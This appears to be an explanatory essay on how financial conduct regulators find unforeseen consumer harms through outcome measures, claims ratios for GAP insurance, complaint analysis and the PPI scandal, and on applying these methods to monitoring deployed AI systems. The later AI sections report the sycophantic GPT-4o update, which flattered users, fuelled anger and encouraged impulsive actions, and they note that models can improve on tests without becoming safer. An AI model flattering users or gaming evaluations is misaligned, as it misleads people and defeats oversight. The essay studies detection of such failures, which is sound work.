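# How conduct regulators detect harms they did not anticipate, and which of their techniques work for monitoring AI systems

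## Conduct regulators, outcomes and harms nobody foresaw

A conduct regulator is a public authority that supervises how firms treat their customers. A prudential regulator checks whether firms hold enough money to stay solvent. A solvent bank can still treat customers badly, for example by selling them insurance they can never claim on. In the UK, the Financial Services Authority did most of both jobs until April 2013, when Parliament replaced it with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

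The FCA writes conduct rules, collects data from firms, fines them and can stop the sale of a product. It does not settle individual disputes. A customer whose complaint to a firm fails can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and whose decisions can bind the firm. If the firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays instead. The National Audit Office examined how well these bodies work together in *Financial services mis-selling* (2016). Their cooperation matters for detection because the firm has the sales file, the ombudsman has the record of the dispute, and the regulator has to combine the two.

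Much of that evidence concerns mis-selling, which means selling a financial product with misleading information or an unsuitable recommendation. Mis-selling accounted for 59% of all complaints to UK financial firms in 2014, most of them about payment protection insurance.

### From checking rules to judging outcomes

A supervisor who checks compliance with rules asks whether the adviser handed over the right document, recorded the customer's income and allowed the required cooling-off period. A firm can pass all these checks and still leave the customer with a product that does not benefit her. In outcome-based supervision, the supervisor looks first at what happened to customers and then works back to what the firm did.

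Tracking outcomes can reveal harms nobody foresaw, because a customer's loss shows up whatever caused it, while a checklist covers only what somebody thought to include. But outcomes arrive late and partly reflect luck, since a well-advised investor can lose money too. Regulators also slip back easily into counting their own work. Malcolm Sparrow, who teaches regulators at Harvard, points out in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (2015) that an agency can report many investigations and a cleared backlog without showing that it affected the problems that mattered. In *Puzzles of measurement* (2010), he argues that agencies set up to reduce harm should account for their performance by the harms they have reduced.

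The UK's main attempt at outcome-based supervision is the Consumer Duty, in force since 31 July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for closed ones. It protects retail customers, who are mostly individuals and very small businesses. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) lays out its layers. At the top is a single principle, that a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Three cross-cutting rules then oblige firms to act in good faith, to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to help customers pursue their financial objectives. The most detailed layer covers four outcomes:

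- Products and services: firms design products around the needs of the people who will buy them.
- Price and value: what customers pay is fair for what they get.
- Consumer understanding: customers have the right information, in time to make a proper decision.
- Consumer support: customers get the help they need, and help after the sale is as good as help before it.

The FCA rulebook section *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a firm to be able to tell from its monitoring whether customers receive each of the four outcomes, whether one group fares differently from another with the same product, and whether anything the firm did or failed to do has harmed a customer. The firm must also be able to trace the root cause of any failure, and must act on what it finds. It need not protect customers from a product's inherent risks if it reasonably believed that they understood and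 accepted those risks.

The cross-cutting rule concerns *foreseeable* harm, but the monitoring rule also covers harm that a firm could not have foreseen. A firm may escape blame for causing such harm, but it must still be able to notice it. The FCA tells firms that customer outcomes are broader than the four headings, and that they need measures beyond complaints. It suggests they check whether they analyse customers as finely when monitoring outcomes as when targeting sales.

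For *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), the FCA surveyed 56 firms and read board reports. It found that some firms used activity figures, such as conversion rates, as a stand-in for outcomes. A conversion rate is the share of prospects who end up buying, so it rises with both good selling and mis-selling.

The FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation that closed on 18 September, proposed taking customers outside the UK out of the Duty's scope and clarifying how far firms in a chain of distributors can rely on each other. Each firm must currently write a report for its governing body on what its monitoring found; the FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports* reviewed the first such reports from 180 firms. According to *FCA CP26/23 Consumer Duty*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the proposals would drop the requirement for a standalone report. The FCA expects to make any new rules in the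 first quarter of 2027.

### Three meanings of "not anticipated"

People who say that nobody anticipated a harm can mean quite different things.

Sometimes people know about a loss without knowing its cause. A small firm in the FCA's 2026 review could see that it was getting complaints. By combining complaint themes with repeat contacts and customer feedback, it worked out that routine queries were turning into complaints because customers got no clear updates and no member of staff was responsible for the case. Any measure that counts the loss will pick up a harm like this, because counting a loss doesn't require knowing its cause.

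A familiar risk can also turn up in an unexpected place. Firms that sell high-risk products know that some applicants cannot afford them, and reject those applicants. Another firm in the same review analysed its rejections and found that certain sales channels were sending it many people without enough income or savings. It ended its relationships with two affiliates, outside parties that it paid to bring in customers. The firm had to split its rejections by channel to find the problem, because a single rate for the whole firm would not have shown where those applicants came from.

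The hardest harms to detect are those nobody has thought to list. Sparrow's *The Character of Harms* (2008) mentions a home insurance project launched by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, Australia's conduct regulator for finance. The Canberra bushfires of 2003 pushed up the cost of rebuilding, which was already well above what some homeowners were insured for. An insurer could pay such a claim in full, as the policy promised, and the family still could not rebuild. The example is imperfect because underinsurance was already a familiar idea in 2003, but a supervisor who checked only whether insurers honoured their policies would have found nothing wrong. To catch a harm like this, somebody has to look at whole cases, or at what customers and staff write in their own words, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

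A harm can be new in this last sense only once. After someone finds it, supervisors can add it to the list, and it becomes a known risk that may turn up elsewhere.

### The four steps of detection

Detecting a harm takes four steps: noticing a signal, confirming that it is real, measuring the size of the harm and finding its cause. A regulator can complete one step and still fail at the next.

One of Sparrow's cases, from product safety, shows that good data make the work much easier. In the early 1990s, American emergency departments saw about 25,000 injuries a year involving baby-walkers, wheeled frames that infants push along with their feet. Hospital records show both that a problem exists and how large it is, because parents take a hurt child to hospital without first deciding whether a manufacturer is to blame. The injuries also had a specific cause, which was infants falling down stairs.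 The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could not justify a complete ban, so it sought a revised voluntary standard that would require walkers to resist tipping when a wheel went over the edge of a step. By 2005, injuries had fallen to 2,600 a year.

Confirming a signal is often harder than this. Sparrow gave a group of police chiefs a puzzle in which calls about domestic violence rise sharply over six months while domestic homicides fall by a third. None of them offered a diagnosis in the short time they had. The rise in calls does signal a change, but more victims may be reporting violence, and an increase in the violence itself is not the most likely explanation. To confirm the signal, a regulator has to find out whether the harm has changed or only how often people report it.

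To measure how common a harm is, a regulator needs to know how many customers there are as well as how many complained. A hundred complaints among a thousand customers suggest a far more common problem than a hundred among a million, and even then they count only the people who complained. A random sample of cases avoids that problem but can easily miss a rare harm. If a harm affects one customer in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 500 randomly chosen files has about a 95% chance of missing it altogether. Complaints can therefore help a regulator notice a harm, but a random sample is usually better for measuring how common it is.

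The difficulty with causes is describing the problem at a scale where somebody can act on it. Sparrow says successful regulators work in a "messy middle ground", on patterns larger than a single incident but smaller than a general class such as air pollution or corruption. For example, infants falling down stairs in walkers is a problem of about the right size, while product safety is far too big.

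### Why some harms stay hidden

To complain, a victim has to notice the harm, blame the right party and bother to report it. If, purely for illustration, half of the victims who reach each step complete it, one victim in eight complains.

In *Invisible harms*, a chapter of *The Character of Harms*, Sparrow describes risks where some instances are visible but most are not, so nobody grasps the scope of the problem. He explains that some harms stay hidden because the perpetrators conceal them. People who commit fraud or embezzlement study the detection systems and avoid them, and their best schemes are never discovered. Other harms have victims who know what happened but cannot or will not report it, as with abuse inside families, blackmail and extortion. In bribery or drug dealing, everyone involved takes part at least partly by choice, so nobody has a reason to complain.

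Mis-selling fits none of these neatly. The seller may have hidden something, but often the customer never learns that the product was wrong for her. The National Audit Office found that many consumers did not know they had a claim, and that others did not pursue one because they thought it would achieve nothing or be too stressful. *Incognito Consumer Harm*, by the legal scholar Yunsieg Kim, examines cases where a company conceals a design choice inside its product. Victims do not complain, lawyers get no clients and American regulators receive no report, so the harm comes to light only through leaks, hacks and whistleblowers. Mark Wood's *Faceless harms* (2026) goes further and considers injuries that victims never consciously experience, for example when algorithmic sorting closes off opportunities to them.

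Crime offers some of the better estimates of how much harm goes unreported, because researchers can survey the public about crimes they have experienced and compare the answers with police records. Overall victimisation in the United States is two to three times the reported rate, according to Sparrow, and between 2006 and 2010 even attacks that involved a weapon and an injury went unreported 31% of the time. A regulator should not expect people who have overpaid for a loan to report it more often than victims report crimes.

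Underreporting also makes comparisons over time and between groups unreliable. Successful campaigns against hidden crimes often increase reports at first, so a supervisor who treats every rise as bad news will punish people who are doing their job well. Delays between the harm and the report make comparisons over time even less reliable. The National Audit Office noted that complaints may reflect old mis-selling, and that the FCA's data on complaints to firms did not identify when the alleged mis-selling took place.

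Suppose 2% of one group suffer a harm and one victim in ten reports it, while 1% of another group suffer it and one in five reports it. Both groups produce two reports per thousand people, although the harm is twice as common in the first. Dai et al. (2025) treat this as a statistical problem and work out what must be true of how people report for a database of reports to reveal real differences in harm between groups.

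### What testing before release leaves out

AI developers do much of their search for harm before a product is released. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer or an outside body picks a failure to look for, such as willingness to help with a fraud, writes prompts or builds tasks that might bring it out, runs the model on them and scores the results against a criterion. Both the prompts and the criterion depend on someone having thought of the failure, so a reply that would hurt a user in some other way passes. Some testers explore without a list and find failures that nobody had listed, but they can try only what occurs to them, and they do not experience the consequences of following the model's advice.

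Another weakness of repeated testing, Gasser et al. (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap*, is that models get better at the tests without necessarily becoming safer in use, as developers and their systems learn what evaluators look for. Sparrow describes a similar problem in policing, where officers in several countries, under pressure to cut reported crime, refused to take reports or recorded serious offences as lesser ones.

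Conduct regulators have spent decades overseeing products after release, when real customers use them. Four questions help decide whether a technique that works on banks will work on AI systems. A "no" to one question does not necessarily rule out every technique. For example, posing as a customer can work even when real customers notice nothing wrong.

1. Can victims see the harm? A bank customer can find an unexpected fee on a statement. Someone who follows a chatbot's confident but poor advice may never learn that there was a better answer.
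2. Can the supervisor see the cases? Financial firms have to keep records and hand them over when the FCA asks. Conversations with an AI system usually sit with the company that runs it, their users may expect privacy, and an outside supervisor may have no right to read them.
3. Is there a standard to judge the cases by? A reviewer who reopens a pension file has rules on suitability and a note of the customer's circumstances. Two careful readers of a long conversation about a failing marriage may disagree about whether the system helped, with no rulebook to settle it.
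4. Does the product stay the same long enough to study? A mortgage can run for decades under one contract. AI developers replace or adjust their models within months, sometimes under the same product name, and a supervisor who takes a year over a finding may end up describing something that nobody uses any more.

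## Choosing measures that register harm of unknown cause

The first task in finding unanticipated harms is to choose outcome measures, which show how customers fared. For example, the share of customers who have to contact a firm twice about the same problem goes up whether the cause is a broken form, a badly trained employee or a confusing letter. An activity measure, such as the share of product reviews that staff completed on time, tracks the firm's own work instead.

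Firms were already reporting activity instead of outcomes before the FCA's 2026 review. In December 2023, the FCA asked 20 larger insurance firms for the latest reports on customer outcomes that their boards or committees had seen. Some of these gave the number of overdue value assessments but included little about what the completed ones had found. A short list of overdue assessments does not show that customers are getting fair value, since a firm can assess a poor product on time every year and still approve it.

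### The claims ratio for GAP insurance

Car dealers often sell car buyers guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance. If the car is stolen or destroyed in a crash, an ordinary motor policy pays what it was worth that day, which may be less than the owner paid or still owes on the loan. GAP insurance covers the difference. Customers can buy it as an add-on from the dealer or as a stand-alone policy.

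The FCA collects the same figures, which it calls value measures, on many types of general insurance. Gangcuangco, in *Reaction to FCA's general insurance value measures data*, listed the first batch, for July to December 2021. GAP insurance compares with two more familiar products as follows:

| Product | Claims accepted | Complaints per 100 claims | Share of premiums paid out in claims |
|---|---|---|---|
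| GAP (add-on) | 97% | 3.3 | 5% |
| GAP (stand-alone) | 97% | 1.4 | 8% |
| Home (buildings only) | 68% | 10.1 | 36% |
| Motor | 99% | 4.7 | 56% |

The claims ratio, which is the share of premiums paid out in claims, takes account of customers who pay for a policy and never use it. Claim acceptance and complaint rates leave them out, because they have no claim to be rejected or to complain about. On those two rates, GAP insurance looks better than buildings insurance, since insurers accepted almost every GAP claim and few claimants complained. Motor Finance Online reported that the FCA regarded the two rates as only some of many measures of value, and pointed out that only 0.34% of customers with add-on GAP policies and 1.8% of those with stand-alone ones had claimed.

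The figures for the whole of 2022 were no better. Insurers sold £308 million of GAP cover at an average premium of £330, according to the FCA's letter to firms, *Concerns about the value of Guaranteed Asset Protection (‘GAP’) insurance* (2023). Only 1.5% of policyholders claimed, and the average payout was £608. Insurers paid out 6.3% of GAP premiums in claims, compared with a median of 35% across the 34 products in the data.

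A regulator can use this ratio to spot poor value without knowing what is wrong with the product, because the ratio compares everything customers paid with everything they got back. It is low if dealers take most of the price as commission, if the insurer refuses valid claims, if the policy excludes the losses people have, or if customers forget that they are insured.

For the same reason, the ratio could not show which fault was to blame, so the FCA had to ask the insurers. Its letter of 20 September 2023 gave them seven days to supply their commission rates and the assessments they had used to judge the product fair value, and 30 days to propose improvements. The FCA had already seen commissions of more than 70% of the premium, and it suspected that dealers could charge so much because they controlled access to the customer.

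The answers did not satisfy the FCA. On 9 February 2024 it announced that insurers with 80% of the GAP market had agreed to pause sales, and in March it asked the remaining firms to do the same. On 24 May it confirmed that four insurers could start selling again, with materially lower commission. It later estimated that the changes would save customers about £70 million. The FCA's *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024) shows that this estimate is a simple projection. If the claims ratio rises from about 6% to about 30%, customers get back an extra £73 million on sales of £308 million.

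### A low ratio is a reason to look

The FCA knew about the problem with GAP insurance before 2022. A 2014 market study had found that insurers paid out only 10% of add-on GAP premiums between 2008 and 2012. The FCA compared this with a range of 30% to 50%, which was deliberately cautious, since the average across general insurance was 64%.

The study also attributed the problem to buyers concentrating on the car, often not knowing that they could get GAP cover elsewhere, and having little chance to compare prices. So from September 2015 dealers had to give customers information about the product and then wait two clear days before completing the sale.

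*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) checked whether the remedy had worked. Add-on sales were 16% to 23% lower than they would otherwise have been, and more than twice as many customers shopped around. But stand-alone policies rose only from 6% to 8% of sales, when the FCA had expected them to reach up to 40%. Add-on prices also fell by much less than the reduction of up to 17% it had expected. The remedy helped some people avoid a poor product but did little to improve it. By late 2021 insurers were paying out about 5% of add-on premiums, compared with 10% in the market study, although the two figures come from different data collections.

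The ratio also looks too low when sales are growing. It divides the claims that insurers pay in a year by the premiums on policies they sell in that year, but the average GAP policy lasts about three years, so most of the claims on new policies are still to come. A rough calculation suggests that the 2022 figure would be low even without this effect. If 1.5% of policyholders claim each year and receive £608 each, the average policyholder gets back about £9 a year, or £27 over three years, which is about 8% of a £330 premium.

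Shrinking sales distort the ratio in the opposite direction. The FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2025* puts the ratio for stand-alone GAP policies at 7% in 2022, 22% in 2023, 104% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The ratio rose so sharply in 2024 because insurers sold far fewer policies while still paying claims on old ones, and the FCA warns that even the 2025 figure may not represent the product's value. Rising prices can also distort the ratio. For motor insurance it fell to 56% in 2023, according to the FCA's *General insurance value measures data 2023*, even though motor insurers made an underwriting loss throughout the year. Premiums had risen quickly and claims had not yet caught up.

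A low ratio can also have an innocent explanation. Some costs of selling and running a policy are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small premium. The FCA treats the ratio as one possible indicator of value and expects firms with unusual figures to explain them.

### From a definition to a retested fix

Setting up measures like these takes five steps: define good and bad outcomes, choose the measures, set and justify thresholds, split the results by group, and test again after a fix. The FCA's July 2026 review of 56 firms found firms making mistakes at each step.

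The definitions need to be specific enough for somebody to recognise a failure, and "good service" is too vague. One firm in the review wrote down what customers of each of its main products should experience when they join, use the service and leave. A bad outcome at the leaving stage might be that a customer cannot get her money out. Another firm learned from complaints that customers were waiting too long for withdrawals because they had to post identity documents. It tried a different way of verifying customers before adopting it fully, and the pass rate for its bank checks improved by 20%.

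A firm should include some measures that change early. The FCA criticised firms for relying on lagging indicators, which change only after harm has occurred. Complaints are usually lagging indicators, so they work best as one measure among several. One firm that sold high-risk trading products used a faster measure. It compared customers' net deposits with their declared income and individually reviewed anyone above a set level. Where it found that people were borrowing to trade, it closed their accounts.

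Measures of speed are easy to mistake for measures of outcomes. After one firm introduced an in-app chat, its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average time to resolve a query fell from four days to under three hours. The FCA presents this as good practice, and customers probably benefited, but neither figure measures whether the answers were right.

A threshold is the level at which somebody has to investigate. Many firms in the review could not explain their thresholds. One had set them for complaints, file review pass rates, client retention and engagement with mortgage reviews, but could not consistently say where they came from. A firm can base a threshold on its own past results, its competitors' results or some outside standard. An insurer that compared its GAP policies with its own history, or with rival GAP policies, might have found nothing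 unusual, because the whole market had been paying out very little for years. The poor value was obvious only when GAP insurance was compared with other kinds of insurance. One firm in the review started from past performance but reconsidered its targets at least once a year, and set some of them above anything it had achieved before.

Splitting the results by group matters because an average can hide a badly treated minority. Suppose a service fails 30% of a group that makes up one customer in 20, and 2% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is 3.4%, which may not alarm anyone. The firm that dropped two affiliates found them by splitting its figures this way. Another firm used a single figure for all its vulnerable customers, so it could not tell whether people in poor health fared differently from people short of money.

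That firm said it had too few cases to split further, which is a real difficulty. In a group of 40 customers with a true failure rate of 5%, a firm should expect two failures, but about one time in 20 it will see five or more by chance. A firm that examines 20 such groups will probably find at least one that looks bad only by chance. It can collect more months of data or read the individual cases before deciding that the group has a problem.

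Retesting after a fix is the step firms most easily forget. One firm found that its live chat was unclear, customers had to keep coming back and staff often failed to solve problems at the first contact. It agreed to improve training, set clearer expectations and handle escalations better. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between employees and did not always resolve complex issues the first time. The FCA gave more credit to firms that checked whether repeat contacts and unresolved cases had fallen.

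### What could serve as a claims ratio for AI

An AI developer has no insurance claims to count, so it needs other evidence of what users got for their time and money. It could measure the share of an AI system's accepted code that programmers delete or rewrite within a month. If the system can change files, the developer could track how often users restore lost data from a backup. If it books travel or fills in forms, the developer could measure the share of tasks that users abandon or finish by hand. These numbers would rise whether the system misread the request, invented a fact or deleted the wrong folder.

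All of these measures need a comparison, because programmers also rewrite code written by other people, and people abandon tasks when they are interrupted. A developer could compare the same kind of work before and after it introduced the system, or randomly assign users to two versions of a model and see whose work lasts longer before someone rewrites it.

Some measures now in use are further from outcomes than this. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper about AI customer service agents, reports two measures for a production agent that helps people manage their payment cards. One is a satisfaction score from a survey after the conversation, calculated as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. The other is a self-service rate, which reflects how far customers manage without human staff. If the agent wrongly told a customer that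 her card was blocked, she might still leave a good rating and never ask for a person. The company would find out sooner if it also counted customers who came back about the same card within two weeks.

Practitioners commonly complain that they lack established measures. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, meaning the normal level of a measure, and how to define an AI system's impact on people. They also wanted thresholds for deviations that would trigger a review. One participant remarked that finance has refined ways of finding indicators of harm, and that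 other sectors are still working towards that. The report lists what practitioners feel they lack, but does not estimate how many developers lack it.

Rao and colleagues also describe a lack of ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct against which to check a system's output. After release, such answers often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist. This is a serious obstacle to judging replies one at a time, but less so to using a measure like the claims ratio. The FCA did not need to decide whether each GAP policy suited its buyer, and a developer can count how much code programmers throw away without judging the quality of each line. Much of the information needed for such measures may already exist in telemetry, the usage data that software sends back automatically. Participants thought the field was not examining telemetry deeply enough.

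User feedback is easier to collect but harder to trust. One participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. Others raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. A large example of this problem had occurred at OpenAI a month before the workshops ended.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

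The cause lay partly in how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. There may have been other causes. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, who said that the update had also launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

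Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. These users seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. However, some expert testers who had spent time talking to it said it felt slightly off.

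Nobody had asked those testers to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to choose between good test results and the testers' vague unease, and it relied on the test results. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the testers' judgement.

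The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then used approval to check the result. A model that had learned to win a thumbs-up by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that an answer was good, because users may be delighted to hear that a reckless plan is brilliant. Any harm would come later, outside the conversation. To detect it, OpenAI could have asked a sample of users some weeks later whether they had acted on the advice and how it had turned out. A sentiment score from an AI judge would have missed this harm in much the same way as the users' ratings.

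OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people acted on bad advice in those few days, so the episode shows that approval can look good while a model's behaviour gets worse, but not how much harm followed.

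OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, it said that it was changing how it collected and used feedback in order to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it announced further changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely.
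- It would give more weight to the judgement of people who had talked to the model.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before the general release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests should help OpenAI catch the same fault again. The commitment to stop a release because experienced testers are uneasy is more useful for catching a fault that nobody has named yet. It is also harder to keep, since next time the company will again have to act on testers' unease despite encouraging numbers.

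## Reading complaints in financial supervision

A regulator can see from a low claims ratio that customers are getting little for their money, but not why. Complaints can help explain why, because customers describe in their own words what went wrong. But a regulator has to do a fair amount of work before it can draw conclusions from them.

### From a complaint to a signal

UK firms sort the complaints they receive into categories and report the totals to the FCA. The Financial Ombudsman Service sees only the disputes that customers take further. The National Audit Office, using the ombudsman's survey, reported that out of every 100 people who complain to a firm, 30 are unhappy with the answer. About ten of those 30 go to the ombudsman, and 15 do nothing more. The regulator therefore gets data from firms that covers many complaints in little detail, and detailed files from the ombudsman on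 a few cases.

Somebody has to code each complaint by product and problem, and the codes limit what anyone can count later. For example, the FCA's data had no category called mis-selling, so the National Audit Office used one called "advising, selling and arranging". An unanticipated harm has no code of its own, so complaints about it end up under the nearest heading or a vague one.

Growth in a vague category can therefore be a clue. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American conduct regulator for consumer finance, asks people who complain about debt collectors to pick the type of debt from a list. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints under "I do not know" ran 240% above the monthly average of the previous two years. These complaints were coded as being about debt collectors, but the CFPB also reads what people write, and it found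 that many of them had seen debts they did not recognise on their credit reports, which pointed to a problem with credit reporting.

Analysts also need to adjust complaint counts for the number of customers. The CFPB does this roughly by comparing states on complaints per resident, and in 2025 Georgia had the most and Vermont the fewest. But a state where a larger share of residents borrow will produce more complaints per resident even if lenders treat everyone alike.

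The uphold rate, the share of complaints decided in the customer's favour, helps show whether complaints have substance. If an advertising campaign doubles the number of complaints and most of the new ones are weak, the uphold rate falls. A high rate at the ombudsman also reflects badly on firms, since they could have settled the upheld cases themselves.

Root-cause analysis traces upheld complaints back to what caused them. A bank that refunds one customer for a policy she could never have claimed on should find out who else bought it after the same sales pitch, including people who have not complained.

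### The disproportionality ratio

Regulators often don't know how many customers a product has. They can still ask whether a problem takes up an unusually large share of the complaints about it. Drug safety agencies use this calculation to look for side effects. In an invented example, 40 of 2,000 complaints about one savings product mention blocked withdrawals, compared with 50 of 20,000 complaints about all other products:

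(40 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 20,000) = 2% ÷ 0.25% = 8

Blocked withdrawals are eight times as common among complaints about this product as among complaints about the others. The calculation includes only people who complained, so it does not show whether the product's customers are eight times as likely to have the problem.

The ratio can also change while the problem stays the same. Suppose the provider raises its fees and 8,000 more people complain about the increase. Blocked withdrawals now account for 40 of 10,000 complaints, and the ratio drops to 1.6, although just as many people are waiting for their money. If every provider blocks withdrawals equally often, the ratio will be close to 1 however many customers are harmed.

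Small counts make the ratio unreliable. If a niche product has only 100 complaints and two of them mention blocked withdrawals, the ratio is again 8. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how much chance could have affected the ratio, runs from about 5 to 12 with 40 such complaints and from about 2 to 32 with two. A supervisor can reasonably act on 40 complaints, but with only two should probably wait for more cases or call the two customers first.

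Repeated testing also creates false alarms. A regulator that tracks 50 products and 40 types of problem calculates 2,000 ratios a month. If chance alone pushes 1% of them over the alarm level, staff will have 20 false alarms to investigate each month. Requiring a ratio to stay high for two months running would cut this to about one every five months, if chance variation is independent from month to month, but it would also delay the detection of a real problem by a month. Reading the complaints is often quicker, since one person can get through 40 in an afternoon.

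### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments if she fell ill or lost her job. *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service* (Thomas, 2016), a review for the ombudsman, cites an FCA estimate that firms sold 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010, for £44 billion in premiums. Some employees earned six times as much commission on a loan if they sold PPI with it. They told some borrowers that the insurance was compulsory, and many others did not know they had bought it.

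People who read individual cases noticed the problem early. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, published evidence of mis-selling in 1995, according to the timeline in its *Banks ‘paying the price’ for PPI scandal*. In 1997 the Insurance Ombudsman Bureau reported that insurers were rejecting claims because of exclusions that nobody had made clear to the customer. The consumer magazine *Which?* raised the same issue in 1998. In 2001 the Financial Ombudsman Service warned that sellers did not always check whether a policy suited the buyer. In 2003 Citizens Advice found that fewer than a quarter of its debt clients with PPI could make a claim.

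In September 2005 Citizens Advice made a super-complaint, a formal complaint by a consumer body about a whole market, about payment protection insurance to the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's consumer and competition authority. *Protection racket* (Tutton and Hopwood Road, 2005), the report behind the complaint, drew on evidence from 270 advice bureaux. Premiums could add 20% or more to the cost of repaying a loan, and exclusions and paperwork stopped many people from claiming. Citizens Advice estimated that 20 million policies were in force.

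The Financial Services Authority (FSA) began regulating sales of general insurance in January 2005. That November, it published its first review of payment protection insurance (PPI), which found poor selling and weak controls, and wrote to the firms' chief executives. It later took enforcement action against 24 firms. In the third phase of its review, three years after the first, only half of customers said the seller had told them about the main exclusions, according to the FSA statement on Wired-Gov. Very few knew that the lender would add the whole premium to the loan and charge interest on it.

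Complaints rose long after the warnings. The early figures below come from Professional Adviser's *Upheld PPI complaints nearing 90%* and the later ones from the National Audit Office, which counted only mis-selling cases.

| Year (April to March) | New PPI cases at the ombudsman |
|---|---|
| 2006/07 | 1,800 |
| 2007/08 | 10,000 |
| 2008/09 | 30,000 |
| 2010/11 | 101,000 |
| 2012/13 | 366,000 |
| 2013/14 | 388,000 |
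| 2014/15 | 201,000 |

About 20 million policies were in force, so 1,800 cases came to roughly one for every 11,000 policies. By then firms had sold two thirds of all the PPI they would ever sell. A supervisor who watched only the number of complaints would have had little reason to worry until most of the harm had occurred.

The uphold rate gave a clearer signal. The ombudsman upheld 89% of PPI complaints in 2008/09 (Pinsent Masons, *Consumer complaints to financial ombudsman soar*), when about half was normal for other products. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Minutes of the ninety fourth meeting of the directors* (2008) record that PPI made up a quarter of the caseload in June 2008. The directors already thought the problem looked systemic and that handling complaints one by one was not the best way to deal with it, so they decided to write to the FSA and ask it to consider wider action.

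In May 2009 the FSA asked firms to stop selling single-premium PPI, the kind that lenders added to the loan. In 2010 it set standards for handling PPI complaints. The British Bankers' Association challenged them in court, lost in April 2011 and dropped the case in May. PPI complaints to firms then rose to 2.3 million in 2014, from fewer than 300,000 in 2009. The ombudsman received 1.49 million between 2001 and January 2016, 93% of them since 2010. Between April 2011 and November 2015, firms paid £22.2 billion to more than 12 million customers.

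The FSA admitted in 2011 that stronger action sooner could have limited the problem. Tony Boorman, then principal ombudsman, told bankers much the same, according to COVER's *FOS warns industry 'addicted' to mis-selling*. Thomas, however, says the ombudsman's letter of 2008 came to nothing, and he doubts that a scheme imposed by the regulator would have got compensation to customers any better than individual complaints did. He may be right about compensation, but stopping sales in 2005 would have spared the people who bought the last third of the policies. The regulator could also have seen from a claims ratio, without any complaints, that PPI was poor value. The ratio would have reflected the high premiums, high commissions and low payouts that the Competition Commission later documented.

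### What the auditors found wrong with the data

The National Audit Office could not tell from complaints data whether mis-selling was falling. Payment protection insurance (PPI) accounted for 51% of all complaints to firms in 2014, and the FCA's data did not show when products were sold, so the auditors could not separate complaints about recent sales from those about sales made years earlier. Mis-selling complaints about other products fell from 256,000 in 2012 to 241,000 in 2013, then rose to 370,000 in 2014, and the auditors saw no clear trend.

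FCA supervisors told the auditors that the type and format of the information they requested from firms did not help them identify mis-selling. The supervisors also used social media, consumer groups and mystery shopping. The FCA said that newer methods of analysis had helped it detect possible mis-selling of self-invested personal pensions early. The auditors could not check this claim properly because the law prevented the FCA from showing them confidential information about firms. Despite their criticisms, the auditors called complaints the best overall measure available.

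The FCA's *National Audit Office report* (2016) accepted the findings. The missing sale date is the easiest fault to fix. If firms report both when they made a sale and when the customer complained, a regulator can, for example, compare complaints made within a year of purchase for policies sold in 2013 and in 2014. That would show whether recent sales are better, even while complaints about old sales keep arriving. This comparison works less well for products like PPI, whose buyers often take years to discover the problem.

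### The American complaint database

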